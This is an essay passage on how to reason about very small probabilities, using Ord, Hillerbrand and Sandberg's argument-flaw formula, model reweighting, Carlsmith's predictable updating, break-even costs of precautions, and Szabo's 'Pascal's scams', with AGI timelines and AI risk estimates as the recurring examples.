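Almost none of these forecasts gave a transformative event a probability well under 1%. Testing forecasts that low would take a great many of them. Suppose a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1 in 1,000 chance each, and none of them happens. If the true chance had been 1% each, there would still have been a 5% chance of this result. So 300 such forecasts would barely be enough evidence that her probabilities were not ten times too low, and only 38 of the tournament's questions, of all kinds, have resolved.

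A recorded near-zero forecast also may not express a firm belief. In a survey published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, people who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. When the question instead asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The format of the question influenced the answers far more than any evidence the respondents are likely to have considered.

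In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the risks humanity faces by 2100. Good and poor short-term forecasters both held a wide range of views on the long term, so we cannot simply trust whoever has been most accurate so far.

The tournament's closest thing to a test is its question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who writes about advanced AI, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1% and the experts at 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1. In that case, a forecast of 1 in 10,000 will have done barely better than either group's.

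## Allowing for the chance that the argument is wrong

So few near-zero forecasts have resolved that a forecaster can't learn from the record how far to trust her own. But if she reached her forecast by an argument, she can ask how likely the argument is to contain a mistake. Newcomb made a mistake about speed in his demonstration against flight, which he thought was as complete as any in physics. A reader who agreed with him entirely made no allowance for that mistake.

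### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to make room for such mistakes. They were writing about disasters that scientists had calculated to be extremely unlikely, but their reasoning applies to any event X. An argument gives the probability of X only on the assumption that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

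where P(X | flawed) is the probability of X if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a forecaster argues that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of arriving by some date. She is 95% confident that her argument is sound, and would put the chance at 10% if it were unsound. Her overall estimate should then be 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.10, or about 0.5%. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If she refined the argument and lowered its estimate to one in a trillion, the total would still be about 0.5%.

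A flawed argument may still have a true conclusion. If LeConte's proof of 1888 failed, his readers still had no reason to think flight was likely. They should have gone back to what they would have believed without the proof. Counting failed years from 1800 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives flight a 3.7% chance of arriving between 1888 and 1903. A reader who was 90% sure of LeConte's proof should therefore have given flight a chance of about 0.4%. That is still near zero, but evidence with a Bayes factor of about 270 would have brought her to even odds.

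The same check applies to the November 2025 forum post that put the chance of AGI by 2032 at perhaps less than 1 in 10,000. One commenter estimated 2–3%. Someone who would give 2.5% without the post's argument has to be at least 99.6% sure that the argument is right to end up at 1 in 10,000.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues collected evidence on error rates. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but by one statistical estimate the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Even though lives depend on the arithmetic, hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

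None of these samples consists of arguments about future technology, and a rounding error seldom overturns a conclusion. But journals don't retract every paper with a serious flaw. We can't infer from these figures how often an argument like Newcomb's fails, but they make it hard to defend 99.99% confidence in a new and complicated argument.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the calculation, in the model and in the underlying theory. Repeating the arithmetic catches only the first kind. Campbell's algebra about the Moon rocket was correct, but his model assumed a wasteful flight plan. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, an American hydrogen bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, because its designers' model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The mistake in Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was in the theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity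 heats rocks.

Long arguments have more places for errors. Before physicists started a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York, an influential analysis put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. Someone who multiplies the probabilities of ten steps to get a tiny chance of AGI faces a similar problem, and one possible error is the multiple-stage fallacy.

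### Why some probabilities stay tiny

The formula doesn't set a minimum probability for every event, because P(X | flawed) can be tiny. Suppose an engineer proves that a particular perpetual motion machine can't work, and there is a 1% chance that she has made a mistake. Even if she has, the machine will almost certainly fail, since conservation of energy rests on a vast number of observations. If its chance of working in that case is one in a billion, its overall chance is about one in 100 billion. A lottery ticket's chance of winning also stays tiny, because the organisers' records of past draws support the odds independently of any one calculation.

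The Brookhaven analysis did have a flaw. It relied on similar natural collisions not having destroyed the Earth, the Moon or visible stars. Five years after the accelerator started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and still got a risk of less than one in a trillion per year.

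A forecaster can also lower the total by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 5% chance of being flawed, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. If X has a 10% chance of happening when both fail, the total falls from 0.5% to about 0.025%. If both arguments rest on one doubtful premise, the second adds little. Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider, an accelerator near Geneva, expected any microscopic black holes to evaporate at once. They also argued that stable black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Adding a second argument like this protects much better against error than quoting an extreme number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of these physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke in a talk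 of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but nobody can be nearly that sure of an argument's premises.

Allowing for a hidden flaw in an argument can lower an estimate as well as raise it, but it barely changes a moderate one. If an argument gives AGI a 30% chance, and a forecaster who is 95% sure of the argument would otherwise say 10%, her total is 29%. When the argument gives a chance of one in a million, however, almost any other estimate is higher, so allowing for a flaw almost always raises the total.

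The same formula lowers extremely high probabilities, so anyone who uses it against confident sceptics has to use it against confident enthusiasts too. Suppose someone extrapolates a trend and concludes that AGI is 99.9% likely by 2036. If he is 95% sure the extrapolation is sound and would say 20% if it were unsound, he should give AGI about 96%, which raises the chance that it does not arrive by then from 0.1% to about 4%.

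Ord and colleagues also applied this reasoning to their own paper. In one of their examples, allowing for a possible flaw in the argument raises a probability from one in a billion to one in a million. Even someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong should end up at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

### Weighting several models

The formula is a weighted average of two models, one that uses the argument and one that does not. A forecaster can include any number of models, and she should adjust their weights according to how well each predicted new evidence.

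Davidson did this with his models of AGI. Suppose we start with equal weights on two models, one with a first-trial probability of 1/10 and the other 1/100. The chance of the 64 failures up to 2020 was 12% under the first model and 61% under the second. Multiplying each model's weight by this chance and rescaling the results to total 100% gives new weights of 17% and 83%. The new weights lower the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 13% to 10%.

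Davidson treated the possibility that AGI can never be built as another model. This model predicts failure every year, so each failure raises its weight, but only slightly if the competing model also made failure likely. If the competing model has a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures raise the weight from 20% to just 23%. If it has a first-trial probability of 1/10, they raise the weight to 67%. Davidson thought that increase was implausibly large, and took it as a reason to prefer first-trial probabilities below 1/20.

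An average of this kind is near zero only if every model with much weight gives a near-zero probability. If a forecaster gives 90% weight to a model that puts AGI at 1 in 10,000 and 10% to a model that puts it at 10%, her total is about 1%. To defend a lower number, she has to say why the second model deserves less weight, because lowering the first model's estimate would barely change the total.

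Reweighting can mislead when someone picks the evidence after seeing the results. For example, a person who had trusted the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament equally could use the mathematical olympiad result alone to raise the experts' weight from 50% to 79%. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions, so most of that shift would come from choosing a surprising question.

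### When intuition and analysis disagree

Suppose an analysis gives AGI a 20% chance by some date, but the forecaster intuitively puts the chance nearer 0.1%. She should first look for the premise that seems wrong to her. She might find that the analysis assumes AI will learn as well from slow, ambiguous feedback as from automatic tests. If she has good reason to think this false, she should correct the premise and recalculate. She should not average the two estimates, because that would leave part of a known mistake in her answer.

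If she finds nothing wrong, she can treat the intuition as a model with its own weight. With 30% on the intuition and 70% on the analysis, her overall probability is 14%. The weight should depend on the intuition's past performance and on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions, regular cues and practice with feedback, which long-range technology forecasts mostly fail to meet. For example, if she started with equal weights and then saw an AI result that her intuition had given a 5% chance and her analysis 30%, the intuition's weight should fall to about 14%.

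Intuition can also lag behind what a person already expects. The philosopher Carlsmith (2023) gives an example from his own experience in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He had long expected researchers to put AI characters into simulated human settings. Yet when a paper appeared about 25 such characters who organised a Valentine's Day party, he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation ourselves. The paper should hardly have moved him, since he had already thought one like it very likely.

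His main subject is the risk that AI destroys humanity. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6, the future model in his example, will be frighteningly capable. You would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if you saw such a model, and at 10% otherwise. Your risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But from a distance the frightening model feels abstract, so you may put the risk in that case at only 20%, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. You could then predict that your estimate will jump for no good reason.

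The rule behind this is that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, so the chance that your probability will grow *x*-fold can be at most 1 in *x*. Someone who gives AGI by 2036 a chance of 1 in 10,000 must be at least 99% sure that no evidence will ever bring her to 1%. Carlsmith applies the rule to Thorstad, who once put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in five million. With that estimate, Thorstad could have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2%. He has since called that estimate too generous, and he doubts that such estimates make good sense. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe can have at most a 1% chance of ever falling to 99%.

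A sceptic can check her estimate by imagining how specific evidence would change it. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will learn unfamiliar jobs as quickly as people do by 2030, and would give AGI by 2036 a 10% chance if that happened, her estimate now should be at least 5%. Carlsmith found a similar inconsistency in his own work. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates implied that he would feel about 92% safe once it existed, but he did not expect to feel that safe.

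The direction of a change can still be predictable. In an example he credits to the AI researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you. Your risk of death is 8%, and you rightly expect it to rise to 10% when no sign appears announcing a clear river, but jumping to 50% would be a mistake.

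The test works only if you trust your later judgement. A passenger with a fear of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise once she is on board, but she should not raise it now. Carlsmith also warns against treating offhand numbers as firm beliefs. Someone who says that the chance of a potato becoming president is 1 in 10⁵⁰, and then says 1 in 10⁴⁰, hasn't received extraordinary evidence in between. When an old estimate was too low, he recommends saying "oops" and correcting it fully.

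### When 0.1% and 1% call for different actions

Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would fully prevent a loss of $1 billion. At a 1% risk it saves $10 million on average, so it is worth buying, but at 0.1% it saves only $1 million, so it is not. The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss prevented, here 0.5%. A $100,000 study with the same effect would be worth buying at either probability, and a $50 million programme would not be worth buying at either. People who disagree about whether a risk is 0.1% or 1% therefore need to settle the disagreement only when the break-even probability lies between their estimates.

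Larger stakes lower the break-even probability. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that we accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from an experiment that could kill all 6.5 billion people then alive. The probability that it does so must then be below about 1 in 6.5 million. A less effective precaution raises the break-even probability. If the $5 million precaution prevented only a tenth of the loss, it would be worth buying only if the probability of disaster were above 5%.

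In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Chappell (2026) argues that even a 1% chance of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within five years justifies urgent research and precautions, since we can't be confident that humanity would survive it for long. He thinks superintelligence will arrive eventually, and that reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance of it within that time. He asks those who disagree whether they think the probability is negligible or think we should ignore it anyway.

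One critic, commenting on *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a forum copy of the essay, put the prior for superintelligence in any one decade at "way less than 1%". He saw little evidence to raise it, because he thought current AI was not leading to superintelligence. He added that even a 1% chance would not justify more safety work, since large organisations already work on the problem and nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist yet.

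The critic's prior treats all decades alike. At 0.1% per decade, the chance of superintelligence would take about 6,900 years to reach 50%. Chappell replied that superintelligence is much more likely in a decade of extraordinary progress, when a fair number of experts take it seriously, than in an average one. The critic answered that Charles Babbage's designs for a mechanical computer had also seemed like very fast progress in the 1840s, a century before the first general-purpose electronic computer. That is a good reason to doubt that success is close, but Chappell needs only a 1% chance of success, so he could accept a 99% chance that progress will stall.

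The critic's case depends on his confidence that current AI is the wrong route. If he is 95% sure of that, and puts the chance of superintelligence within a decade at 0.1% if he is right and 10% if he is wrong, his overall estimate comes to about 0.6%. Another commenter reached 0.5% by spreading a 25% chance evenly over ten decades and then dividing the next decade's share by five. Both figures are rough guesses, but they are well above 0.1%.

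The critic's objection about usefulness is stronger, because it applies whatever the probability is. Chappell admitted that he didn't know enough about safety research to judge it. A serious risk can justify looking for useful precautions, but each expensive one still needs evidence that it would work.

### Szabo's "Pascal's scams"

The computer scientist Nick Szabo objects to acting on small probabilities when the evidence is poor. He uses the term "Pascal's scams" for movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. The term refers to the philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. In a passage reposted in *Probability* (2013), Szabo argues that when evidence is poor, nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and new evidence is as likely to divide the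 estimate by some factor as to multiply it by the same factor.

He is right that such estimates are fragile, but this symmetry conflicts with the rule Carlsmith uses. If a person at 0.1% expects evidence that is equally likely to take her to 1% or to 0.01%, her average future estimate is about 0.5%, so that should be her estimate now. To stay at 0.1%, she must consider the tenfold fall ten times as likely as the tenfold rise. Szabo adds that a fall is more likely, because people readily imagine dangers, but he doesn't say how much more likely, and unless he does, fragility is a reason to raise a tiny estimate.

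Szabo accepts work on one improbable danger, asteroids, in comments on *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, a 2012 discussion of his essay. Astronomers can calculate the odds from data, engineers can simulate and test ways to deflect an asteroid, and further observation improves the estimate. He says most of the future technologies people fear fail these tests. AGI did badly on them in 2012. It does better now because researchers can measure how AI systems improve and test some precautions on them, but it still does far worse than asteroids.

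Another participant proposed a more useful standard, that a project must offer a better chance of success per dollar than the alternatives. A search costing about $100 million had found more than 90% of the largest asteroids, and work on AI should compete with projects like that. This standard also guards against people who invent enormous stakes to get money, since preventing extinction is equally valuable whatever the cause.

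Some people prefer to ignore every probability below a fixed threshold. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, objects that any threshold is arbitrary. The same danger can also fall above or below the threshold depending on the time period used. A person who ignores probabilities below 0.5% would ignore a risk stated as 0.1% a year but act on the same risk stated as 1% a decade.
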